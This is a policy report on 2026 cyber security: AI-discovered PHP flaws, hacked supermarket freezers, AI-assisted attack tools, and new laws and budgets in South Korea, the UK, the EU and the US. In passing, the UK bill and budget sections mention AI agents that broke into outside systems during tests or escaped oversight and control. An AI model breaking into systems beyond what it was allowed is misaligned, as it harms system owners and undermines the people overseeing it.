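The internet company Cloudflare estimates that PHP runs on the servers behind almost 70% of websites. The two flaws made public in October had been in PHP for more than a decade. Both were mistakes in how PHP handles memory, and under some conditions they let an outsider run commands on a server without a password. OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported them to PHP's developers on the same day in August, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The developers kept the reports secret while they prepared a fix.

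| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaws privately |
| 12 to 18 October | OpenAI briefs the NCSC |
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October | Details leak, and the PHP Foundation announces that a fix is coming |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP's developers release the fix, reportedly a day earlier than planned |
| 22 October | 32 British government services are offline, and attempted attacks number in the millions |

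OpenAI wrote that it had led a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies for two months, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live* (2026). Washington had set up Gold Eagle to do much the same work. OpenAI also said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to LBC's *Websites around the world taken offline after AI finds ‘critical’ security flaw*. By 17 October, though, somebody outside the coalition apparently knew about them. The attempt on Amazon's decoy came from an anonymous address, and Amazon could not tell how the sender had learned of the flaws, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.

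The leak then set off a rush of attempts to exploit the flaws. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had seen thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours (LBC, *'Millions' of exploitation attempts as 'critical' flaw sees websites taken offline*, 2026). Gavin Millard of the security company Tenable said AI made it quick for attackers to identify the flaws from the fix.

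The NCSC and the US National Security Agency both advised organisations that could not update immediately to consider taking their systems offline. Many governments took their own systems offline, including the Dutch digital identity service DigiD, the websites of French local government offices and Belgium's foreign ministry. In Britain, a minister told the House of Lords that 32 government services were unavailable and four were partly unavailable, mostly as a precaution, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*. The Office for Budget Responsibility closed its website a week before the Budget. The government said no large public-facing critical service was affected.

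Officials had accepted a definite outage to avoid a possible break-in, a choice South Korean banks had been reluctant to make. By 24 October nobody had reported a successful attack through the flaws, according to the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026), which cited the BBC. That was only three days after the fix, and a careful intruder can stay hidden longer, but the early result was far better than expected from the number of attempts.

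Under the 14-day limit in Cyber Essentials, a firm could have waited until 4 November to install the update.

### Small websites and the companies that host them

According to Infosecurity Magazine, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said on 3 November that the centre had sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and Early Warning alerts about PHP. Messages like these are harder to dismiss than an open letter to all businesses, but the figure does not show how many recipients installed the update.

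Many small firms would not have known who was responsible for updating the PHP software on their server. Automatic updates for WordPress, a popular program for building websites, do not replace that software, though owners who had turned them on could easily think they were safe. LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* reports that the security company Wordfence advised owners to find out who maintained their server.

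A firm that rented space from a well-run hosting company may not have needed to do anything. PHP's developers gave the patches in advance to the makers of Linux systems, who could then supply updated versions within hours or days. In the United Arab Emirates, hosting companies updated their shared servers and told customers to check their PHP version and restart their web services, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE firms race to patch AI-discovered PHP flaw* (2026). Cloudflare had begun blocking suspicious requests to its customers' sites before the flaws became public, though it called this a stopgap.

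Firms with an old server of their own were in a much worse position. PHP's developers no longer support version 8.1 or anything older. Vesti, citing Reuters, reported that about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million servers observed by Censys, a company that scans the internet, ran versions with no fix available at the time. The developers released limited repairs for three older versions, but Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026) explains that these were for users who build the software from its source code. Few small firms can do that. Satnam Narang of Tenable expected some old systems to wait months for a fix or never get one.

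Hosting companies are therefore a better target for government warnings than individual website owners, many of whom do not know what PHP is.

### Supermarket freezers

The refrigeration attacks caused more visible damage than the PHP flaws. On the night of 11 October, hackers took control of refrigeration at about 700 shops in France and turned up the heating that normally melts ice off the cooling coils. Food spoiled and at least 15 fires started, according to The Indian Express' *How hackers took control of supermarket fridges across Europe*, which cites the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. A second wave on 2 November hit shops in other countries, including Sweden, Belgium and Ireland, with some freezers set to 50°C.

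An attack on a supplier of refrigeration equipment also affected three sites of the French national blood service. Alarms alerted staff, who moved the blood products before any were lost.

Similar attacks had happened earlier. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) describes one in May that broke compressors and spoiled food in the industrial freezers of an Israeli food plant. The head of the Israeli firm that investigated blamed Iranian military hackers. The Pentagon is treating freezer failures at American bases in August as a suspected hack. On 9 November France accused a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard of carrying out the October attacks. Iran denied responsibility. Nobody has established that the same unit carried out the November wave.

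The attackers got in through refrigeration controllers, which shops connect to the internet so that staff or technicians can check temperatures remotely. Many of these controllers could be reached by anyone who found them. According to The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026), ANSSI's head, Vincent Strubel, blamed the French breaches on direct exposure to the internet and weak passwords. Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of the controllers, said most of the affected ones were older products that no longer received security updates. Installing every available update would still have left these products at risk.

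Horne cited the French attacks in his speech of 3 November as an example of how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure. But the attacks are poor evidence about AI. Experts found no sign that AI was involved, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), and getting past a default password does not require it.

They are better evidence about warnings. The security company Forescout told Bloomberg that nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems were still exposed in the week before 2 November, when the French attack had been in the news for about a fortnight. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* reports that another company, Rapid7, counted nearly 1,000 after the second wave. The two companies may count differently, but some owners had probably disconnected their controllers after seeing other shops lose their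 stock. A butcher in Athens switched off the Wi-Fi on a refrigeration unit after it had been set to 150°C.

The NCSC contacted British organisations with exposed controllers. On 5 November the FBI, CISA and three other US government departments jointly warned owners to take the controllers off the public internet where possible and put remote access behind a firewall, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*. The advice was clear and a shop could follow it in an afternoon, but it came more than three weeks after the French attack and three days after the second wave.

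### The British and American warnings about AI attacks

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. Attackers were combining tools like Artex with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency named five other tools like Artex. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch had found such tools running on 8,105 machines, though some probably belonged to legitimate testers.

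The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new. The tools mostly looked for leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected connections between programs. They work faster than human hackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Firms benefit from this only if they are watching their systems, which makes the South Korean banks' long delays look worse. Regulators found that the financial firms they checked often lacked round-the-clock monitoring.

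The agency's new advice went further than the British ministers' letter in April. It still recommended Cyber Essentials, but also told security teams to limit how many requests one user can make, remove details from error messages that could help an attacker, and plant false passwords or files that no legitimate user would touch. An AI agent that tries one of these decoys loses time and reveals its presence. A large company can use this advice, but a small firm would need its IT supplier to act on it.

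On 1 December, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The government's certificate allowed far more time.

The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using Artex. On 5 December it warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Some government bodies had been breached. Artex was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, disclosed an AI attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that apparently caused no loss of personal data.

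By then so many companies needed help that security firms could not keep up. Some of the criminals could not keep up either. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, citing Reuters, describes an American company that offered to pay its attackers and was told to wait until they had capacity. A small firm without a security company already under contract would probably have struggled to find help in those weeks.

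### What difference the spring notices made

South Korea provides the best evidence, because regulators there checked whether firms had acted. By 8 October they had reviewed 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 (23.4%). Common problems were missing patches, poor oversight of systems that manufacturers no longer supported, and weak login checks on systems open to outsiders. These gaps remained months after the FSC's spring meetings with security chiefs. The commission's secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, said it was "deeply troubling" that firms still missed basic requirements after repeated calls for inspections.

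This does not prove that the notices failed, because nobody published a comparable check from before April, and the share of firms with deficiencies may have been higher then. Firms that followed the advice and kept attackers out would also rarely make the news. Two of the five largest commercial banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected attempted intrusions in the same campaign and blocked them without losing data. It is unknown whether they succeeded because of the spring warnings or because of protections they already had.

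The systems set up over the summer to share information about security flaws were also poorly suited to the attacks on the banks, because a bank could not learn from KISA's alerts that its own website for loan brokers exposed too much customer data.

Specific alerts produced more visible action than the general notices had. British departments took services offline within about a day of the PHP announcement. They had been warned about a specific piece of software and had a simple choice between updating it and switching it off. The April letters, by contrast, had asked boards to discuss cyber security at their next meeting. But TechRadar attributes several outages in November, including at banks and in American air traffic control, to organisations rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks.

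## Autumn 2026: from voluntary guidance to legal duties

Most companies could legally ignore the letters and alerts of the spring and summer. That became harder in South Korea and the EU in the autumn. A stricter Korean privacy law and the EU's first reporting duties for makers of connected products both had a start date of 11 September 2026, and most of South Korea's amended Network Act followed on 1 October. The UK's main cyber security bill was still not law at the start of December, and ministers were relying on large firms to set requirements for their suppliers.

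| Measure | Who has to act | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Network Act | Telecoms companies and online services | Report incidents within 24 hours | Start date 1 October 2026 |
| South Korea, privacy law | Organisations that hold personal data | Tell people about possible leaks | Start date 11 September 2026 |
| South Korea, disclosure rules | All listed companies | Publish information about their security | Draft, planned for 2027 |
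| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres, larger IT providers | Report serious attacks within 24 hours | Not yet law |
| UK, Cyber Resilience Pledge | Firms that choose to sign | Check suppliers for Cyber Essentials | Voluntary |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | Report flaws that attackers are using within 24 hours | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |

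### South Korea's amended Network Act

The National Assembly passed the amendment on 12 March, before the Mythos announcement, in response to the large breaches of 2025. According to the law firm Yulchon, most of it was to take effect on 1 October, the day after the breach at Shinhan Bank came to light.

In several of the 2025 cases, companies reported late and the damage spread. The amended Act lets officials investigate on signs of a break-in alone, as the October 2025 plan proposed, and lets MSIT demand documents. An incident investigation committee first considers whether an investigation is necessary, and also advises on whether officials should enter the company's premises. Its 13 members come from universities, security companies and public bodies such as KISA, and anyone with a stake in the company must stand aside. Shin & Kim report that MSIT convened the committee on 19 May as an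 advisory body, more than four months before the law required it. The ministry still had to define how strong the signs of a break-in must be.

Companies must also report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, according to Hwawoo. The deadline does not help much if a company is as slow to notice an intruder as KB Kookmin Bank was. A firm that never checks its records could report an intrusion months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

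Larger providers must also appoint an executive as CISO to manage the security staff, draw up the security budget and report to the board. Providers above a certain size must set up a security committee. DigitalToday reported in March that the government would specify in a later decree which companies need an executive CISO. Control over the budget is probably the most useful of these changes, since a new title will mean little if the CISO still ranks below the head of IT, as CISOs do at the country's main commercial banks. From April 2027 MSIT will also rate the security of large companies in certain industries and publish the results.

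### Korean fines, disclosure and hacking without consent

The amended Network Act allows a fine of up to 3% of revenue if a company suffers two or more incidents within five years through intent or gross negligence. The privacy law raises its maximum fine from 3% to 10% of revenue. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that the higher fine applies, among other cases, to repeated violations within three years or to a breach that harms at least 10 million people, again through intent or gross negligence. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fines under the two laws are 30 billion and 100 billion won.

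The accounting firm Samil PwC (2026) describes a draft rule that would extend security disclosure to all listed companies from 2027, as the government had promised. The existing rule covers listed companies with revenue of at least 300 billion won. The draft would also end exemptions for public bodies, financial companies and small firms. Disclosure can help customers and investors compare companies, but only if the information is accurate. When officials checked a sample of existing disclosures, 52.5% needed correcting.

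The Korea Times reported in July that MSIT is also preparing a law that would let authorised hackers test companies without their consent, under conditions the ministry had not yet specified. Such tests could find weaknesses like Shinhan's exposed service for loan brokers, even at firms that refuse to look for their own flaws. The ministry will need to write the conditions carefully, because a test can interrupt a live payment system and a company under attack cannot easily tell an authorised hacker from a criminal.

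### The British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK has had security duties for essential services since 2018, when it adopted the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations. They cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. The Bill would add four groups, which Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* sets out with their thresholds:

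- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner;
- medium and large managed service providers, the companies that run other organisations' IT;
- companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electrical load in consumer appliances, such as car chargers;
- suppliers that a regulator designates as critical.

Under the present rules, organisations have to report only incidents that have significantly disrupted a service, so a hospital need not report hackers who have got in and are waiting to lock its files. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, organisations would have to report incidents that could cause significant harm, with a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The report would go to the regulator and the NCSC at the same time. Data centres, digital services and managed service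 providers would also have to tell customers likely to be affected. The consultant Felix writes in *Building a resilient nation* that the maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of global turnover.

The Bill has moved slowly. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025, and the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page shows that it reached the House of Lords in June 2026. The Lords amended it, and it went back to MPs for debate in the autumn. Around the start of December, ITPro still called the Bill "upcoming" and said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

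The 24-hour deadline will not apply as soon as the Bill becomes law, because the government must first consult, pass further regulations and give firms time to adjust. The same steps must come before ministers can use a new power to direct regulators and regulated organisations to act against an imminent threat to national security. In an emergency like the one over PHP, ministers could then order an electricity company to install a patch, whereas today they can only advise it to do so.

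The government also used the Bill to respond to incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. An amendment of 19 October would help the government find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller, in *Cyber security*, explains that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. A minister could not immediately give MPs an example of a case it would cover. Miller runs a company that monitors AI agents and wants stricter rules, but the complaint that the clause leaves out near misses is fair, because those incidents offer lessons with the least harm.

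### Why the Bill leaves out most small firms

The Bill covers services whose failure would disrupt daily life, which excludes small accountants and shops. It also excludes smaller managed service providers, although a regulator could designate a small company as a critical supplier. The government estimates that the legislation would cost under £150 million a year, compared with the estimated £14.7 billion that attacks cost British businesses. The Bill would therefore pay for itself if it reduced those losses by about 1%. Extending its duties to every small firm would cost far more, and the twelve regulators could not inspect them all.

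Many small firms should still benefit indirectly, because they leave security to an IT supplier that the Bill may cover. The smallest firms may gain least if their suppliers are also small.

The Bill's scope is limited by industry as well as by size. Food and retail are outside the NIS rules, so the Bill would not have required a supermarket to secure its freezers. Lord Birt told the House of Lords that it left out too much of the economy, and proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding industries as threats changed. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government rejected a single regulator. The present system lets the water regulator concentrate on pumps and the health regulator on patient records, but the government admits that enforcement has been uneven.

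### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

Ministers have tried to reach some of the remaining firms through their customers with the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which is voluntary and mainly for medium and large organisations. The UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge declaration* (2026), published a week after the ministers' April letter, turns much of the same advice into commitments with deadlines. A firm that signs must register for Early Warning within one month and for a tool that checks suppliers' certificates within two. All its board members must take NCSC training within three months and then every year.

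The signatory must also audit which companies in its whole supply chain hold Cyber Essentials and discuss the result at board level. According to the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Pack*, it can decide by risk which suppliers need a certificate, but if it exempts a supplier, it must get assurance about that company's security in another way. The audit may be more valuable than the promise to require certificates, because many boards have probably never seen a list of which suppliers are certified.

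Suppliers can refuse the requirement only if they can afford to lose the customer. More than 60 organisations had signed the pledge by its launch in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories*. They include Vodafone, Nationwide and Marks & Spencer, which lost about £300 million in profit after an attack that reportedly came through a third party. If 60 signatories each required a certificate from 200 suppliers that lacked one, up to 12,000 firms would have to get certified, equal to more than a quarter of the standard certificates issued in 2025. The real number will be lower if signatories share suppliers or exempt many of them. Signatories also face no fine for doing little.

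The government can apply the same pressure to its suppliers. Defence Digital's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence asked all its industry partners to reach the lowest level of the ministry's own security certificate by 31 December. That level includes Cyber Essentials certification for business-critical systems.

### What the EU requires

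The EU has one law for organisations that run important services and another for companies that make software and devices. The first is the network-security directive, NIS2. As adopted in 2022, it mainly covers medium and large organisations in listed industries. They must manage their security risks and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Each member state writes these duties into its own law.

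The Cyber Resilience Act applies to almost any product that connects to a device or network, from operating systems to household gadgets. Its reporting duties began on schedule on 11 September. If a manufacturer has reliable evidence that attackers are using a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and later a final report. Reports go through a single online platform to ENISA and a national response team. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that these duties also apply to British, American and other foreign companies that sell in the EU. The Act mostly excludes cloud services that are not part of a product, as well as medical devices, which have their own rules.

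Before September, companies mostly shared information about flaws voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*). The new reporting duty should give defenders earlier warning of attacks, but it does not cover the backlog of flaws that AI has found and nobody is known to have exploited. It also did not yet apply to the organisations that look after open-source software, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

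The larger change comes on 11 December 2027, when the EU will begin requiring products sold there to be secure by design and to receive security updates throughout their lifecycle. Legal 500's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still gave that date in mid-November. Importers and sellers will not be allowed to offer a product if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules. After the refrigeration attacks, the Act could prevent similar attacks on future products, but the old controllers in shops will stay as they are until their owners replace or disconnect them.

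### Whether fines punish the victims

Lim Jong-in, a former South Korean presidential adviser on cyber security, argued in October that higher fines would not solve the problem. In The Korea Times' *Fines won't fix problem*, Lim said that hacked companies "are victims, too", that their skills and budgets differ widely, and that people cannot keep up with AI agents. Lim wanted the presidential office to lead a task force and develop a shared Korean security platform that would use AI to watch how each user behaves and restrict access when something looks wrong.

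This argument is stronger for small firms than for the banks whose breaches prompted it. The banks had large security budgets, and financial firms did not need a national platform to close the basic gaps that regulators found. They had left those gaps open despite repeated requests.

Fines for breaches give firms more reason to buy protection if the regulator exempts firms that already have it. Suppose again that a firm will not spend £10,000 a year on protection because this would save it only £5,000 in average losses, by cutting its yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 5%. If the regulator fines every breached firm £100,000, the saving rises to £10,000 and the purchase breaks even, but a firm that buys the protection still pays an average of £5,000 a year in fines. If the regulator fines only breached firms that lack protection, buying it saves £15,000 a year and the firm pays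 no fines.

South Korea's new maximum fines are mostly of the second kind, because they depend on intent or gross negligence. This answers much of Lim's objection. A bill that a parliamentary subcommittee took up in April would be harder on firms. According to Shin & Kim, a company sued over a breach would have to prove it was not at fault, and a company at fault would pay the full cost of the official investigation. A small firm with poor records could lose such a case even if it had been careful.

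The British government met a similar objection on 3 December, when it announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT warned that the ban could risk "criminalizing victims" or leave those who obeyed it with long disruption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. A hospital that cannot restore its files deserves much more sympathy than a bank that missed a patch. The ban is meant to make attacks on those it covers unprofitable, but the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators included, so criminals may not know which ones are barred from paying.

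Medium and large organisations would also have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days. Officials had originally wanted reports from all victims and a chance to step in before anyone paid (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

Others think the duties fall on the wrong companies. In October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that AI incident reporting might apply only to the "victims" that run essential services and not to AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The EU's approach to software makers partly avoids this problem. A manufacturer can fix a flaw once for all its customers, including small firms that no regulator will inspect. Customers will probably pay for some of that work through higher prices, but they would pay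 much more if each had to find the flaw alone.

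## September to December 2026: budgets and staff for the coming year

On 28 April 2026 Ryu Je-myeong, South Korea's second vice science minister, told lawmakers that the government would include the cost of stronger security in the 2027 budget, DigitalToday reported. The National Assembly passed that budget on 2 December. It includes a record sum for AI, but nobody has published how much will go to security. In October the UK announced £314 million for AI and cyber security without saying how many years the money would cover. In the United States, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut CISA's funding for 2027, then announced in late November that the agency was hiring hundreds of people.

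### What South Korea was spending before the promise

The science ministry (MSIT) both promotes the AI industry and responds to hacking at private companies, so its accounts can be used to compare spending on the two. Lee Hoon-ki, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained the figures from the ministry, and Kang Tae-jin (2026) of the Korean outlet Asia News Agency published them in September.

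| MSIT spending, in won | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing and responding to hacking | 63.4 billion | 79.5 billion | 79.1 billion |
| All cyber security | 325.1 billion | Not reported | 366.3 billion |
| AI | 1.14 trillion | 3.41 trillion | 5.09 trillion |
| Hacking response compared with AI | 5.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| All cyber security compared with AI | 28% | Not reported | 7.2% |

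If spending on hacking response had grown as fast as AI spending since 2024, it would have reached about 283 billion won in 2026. Lee argued that the two should grow together because wider use of AI brings more attacks. But the ratio between them is a poor guide to how much the ministry needs. It fell mainly because AI spending more than quadrupled, and the ministry does not need ten times as many people to investigate break-ins when it buys ten times as many processors.

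The 2026 cut is harder to defend. The budget for hacking response fell by 423 million won, or 0.5%, after a year in which reported incidents rose by 26%. Lawmakers approved that budget before Mythos was publicly known, but they already knew about the breaches at SK Telecom and KT.

The government's own data centre had a similar problem. Kim Yong-hoon, a reporter for the Korean business daily Herald Business, reported on a fiscal research institute's analysis of the centre's 2026 budget request. The request cut information security funding by 6.4%, to 11.4 billion won. Of the centre's 2,343 pieces of security equipment, 963 were past their intended service life, and the request covered replacing 191. The team analysing cyber threats had already shrunk from 40 people to 30.

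South Korea's Foreign Ministry has a proposed security budget of 15.5 billion won for 2027, up from 3.8 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea 2027 budget puts money behind Opcon transfer* (2026). The increase followed a hack at the academy that trains the country's diplomats. The ministry plans to hire consultants to review its systems and then replace the oldest and most frequently attacked ones.

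### The 2027 budget and the missing centre

The cabinet approved MSIT's 2027 budget proposal of 29.65 trillion won on 1 September, including 9.42 trillion for AI, up 84.3% in one year. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in iNews24 that 3.85 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors for a Korean frontier model. That sum is about 49 times what the ministry spent on hacking response in 2026. The proposal also covered AI models for security and technology to detect AI attacks, but Seo's breakdown has no separate sum for either.

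The proposal left out the running costs of KISA's Vulnerability Management Centre, which analyses new flaws and tells companies what to do about them. MSIT had asked for the money, but the government dropped it when setting its priorities. Lee Ju-hee, the lawmaker whose question had led Ryu to make the promise in April, raised the omission at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, iNews24 reported. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon blamed tight finances and said he would try to secure the money if lawmakers took an interest.

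The ministry's budget was growing by a quarter, so tight finances are a weak explanation. The size of the request is not public, but even if the centre cost as much as the whole hacking-response programme, it would take less than 0.3% of the ministry's proposed budget. The government had announced the centre only three months earlier.

KISA can run the centre for a while with its existing staff and budget. According to ZDNet Korea, the agency had a budget of 355.2 billion won for 2026 and had 751 of its 809 posts filled at the start of the year. But analysts who sort flaws at the centre cannot also investigate break-ins, and there were many in October.

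Lawmakers from both main parties criticised the government again on 23 October, two days after the PHP emergency began. An opposition lawmaker said that security had failed at 15 of the ministry's 75 affiliated bodies. Bae replied that ministries were preparing a joint security plan and would publish it soon, Segye Ilbo reported. By then, the budget proposal had been public for more than seven weeks. Under South Korea's constitution, the Assembly can increase a proposed budget item only with the government's consent, so it could not have restored the centre's money unless the government agreed.

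The budget that passed on 2 December gave MSIT 29.73 trillion won, 81.5 billion more than the proposal, according to Segye Ilbo. SBS reported that the ministry released only about two pages of explanation. None of the amounts that news outlets quoted from it is for security, so it is unclear whether the budget restored the centre's running costs.

The increase would be large enough to pay for the centre, as it slightly exceeds the whole hacking-response budget for 2026. But it is a net figure, and lawmakers may have added much more to some programmes while cutting others. The centre was also competing for funds with a plan to help smaller firms buy AI-based security services, for which MSIT was seeking 50 billion won in late November, as Choi Hyo-kyung and Seo (2026) reported in iNews24. The public cannot check whether the government kept Ryu's promise until the ministry publishes a detailed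 breakdown.

South Korean banks have been more open about their plans. According to The Korea Times' *Major banks plan bigger cybersecurity budgets for 2027* (2026), Hana Bank intends to spend more than 100 billion won on security in 2027, over 50% more than in 2026. KB Kookmin Bank also plans to exceed 100 billion won, and NH NongHyup Bank is considering about that much. Each would spend more on its own security than MSIT spent in 2026 on hacking response for the whole private sector. The difference makes sense because a bank must pay for its own equipment and monitoring, while the ministry mostly coordinates and investigates. With that budget, the ministry's programme could do little if it had to protect firms directly.

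A bank may also spend less than it budgets. Lee Jung-ah (2026), a reporter for the Korean news agency Newspim, cited regulators' figures showing that the 20 financial firms with the most computer outages used only 69.6% of their security budgets in 2025, and that seven of them cut those budgets in 2026.

### What the British package pays for

John Healey, the British chancellor, announced most of the UK's new money on 24 October, four days before the Budget and in the same week as the PHP emergency. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out the three largest items in the table below. Infosecurity Magazine reported the other two.

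| Recipient | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million, in addition to its existing budget | Testing new models, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre at the NCSC | £70 million | AI tools to find flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Developing AI agents for defence, including a £25 million fund for British companies |
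| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to AI agents that get out of control |
| Public bodies | £24 million | Advanced AI technology for their own defences |

The Cyber Shield money also pays for planning a "sandbox", a scheme in which infrastructure operators and others could try out AI agents under special rules. An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching a network for a flaw and then testing it.

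The total depends on what one includes. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives the Budget's figure for strengthening cyber defences as £154 million, which matches the combined funding for the NERV Centre, the Cyber Shield and public bodies. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from techUK, the technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million for "AI security". This includes £165 million for protection against biological threats but leaves out the agentic security unit and the funding for public bodies.

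The £154 million is the spending most directly related to the autumn attacks. AISI's funding pays for finding out what new models can do, which governments need to know to decide when to issue a warning, but it does not fix vulnerabilities in anyone's servers. The agentic security unit deals mainly with AI systems that break into computer systems without being told to, rather than with criminals who use AI deliberately.

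HM Treasury did not state how many years any of the five amounts covers. The NERV Centre's £70 million would be generous for one year, but spread over four it is £17.5 million a year. The Treasury could easily have included the periods, because the longer text of its announcement specifies three years for a £23 million addition to an institute that studies AI and the economy. The government's 2025 spending review had given AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so the new money would raise the institute's funding by half if it covers the same years.

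It is also unclear when the tools will be ready. Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced the Cyber Shield in April. The first published funding came six months later. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Treasury did not say when the tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight. Oversight matters because an agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's server could do as much harm as some attackers.

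James Mackay, who runs the security training company MetaCompliance, welcomed the money but pointed out that most of it goes to defence at the national level. Mackay sells training and wants more spending on it, but his description is accurate. A dental practice will benefit from the NERV Centre only if the centre finds a flaw in the practice's systems and somebody then fixes it. Help for individual firms came separately, in November.

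### Cuts and hiring at CISA

CISA had lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, within months of President Trump's return to office in January 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026), around 600 of them accepted a buyout, and almost all senior officials left. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported in April 2026 that CISA would normally have led efforts to bring a model like Mythos to water and gas companies. Instead, the White House's national cyber director led the response, and the administration was already proposing more cuts at CISA for the following year.

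Accounts of those cuts differ. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* puts the reduction requested for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, at $385 million and about 867 posts. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, give $700 million and up to 900 more layoffs. The staffing figures are close, so the two dollar amounts may be measured from different base years. Even the lower amount would be a serious cut for an agency this short of staff.

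Administration officials disagreed about what CISA needed. In June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, whose department includes CISA, said the agency probably needed about 600 more employees and that hiring them could take a year. By September about 250 people had provisional job offers but were still waiting for security clearance.

Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run CISA, would not tell senators on 19 November whether the agency's budget should rise or fall. He wanted to study the gaps first and said, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security." That is generally true, as with the South Korean banks' unspent budgets, for example, but it is less convincing for CISA, which was short of staff. Senator Elissa Slotkin mentioned a threat to water systems that CISA had identified in July and that its staff then briefed the states about. The proposed cuts covered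 the programmes that give such warnings.

Six days after the hearing, the White House changed direction. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical jobs, expected to hire over 400 more in the coming months, and was no longer subject to the usual hiring limits. If the shortfall of nearly 1,000 that lawmakers cited at the hearing already accounted for the first 200, the further hires would still leave the agency almost 600 people smaller than in January 2025.

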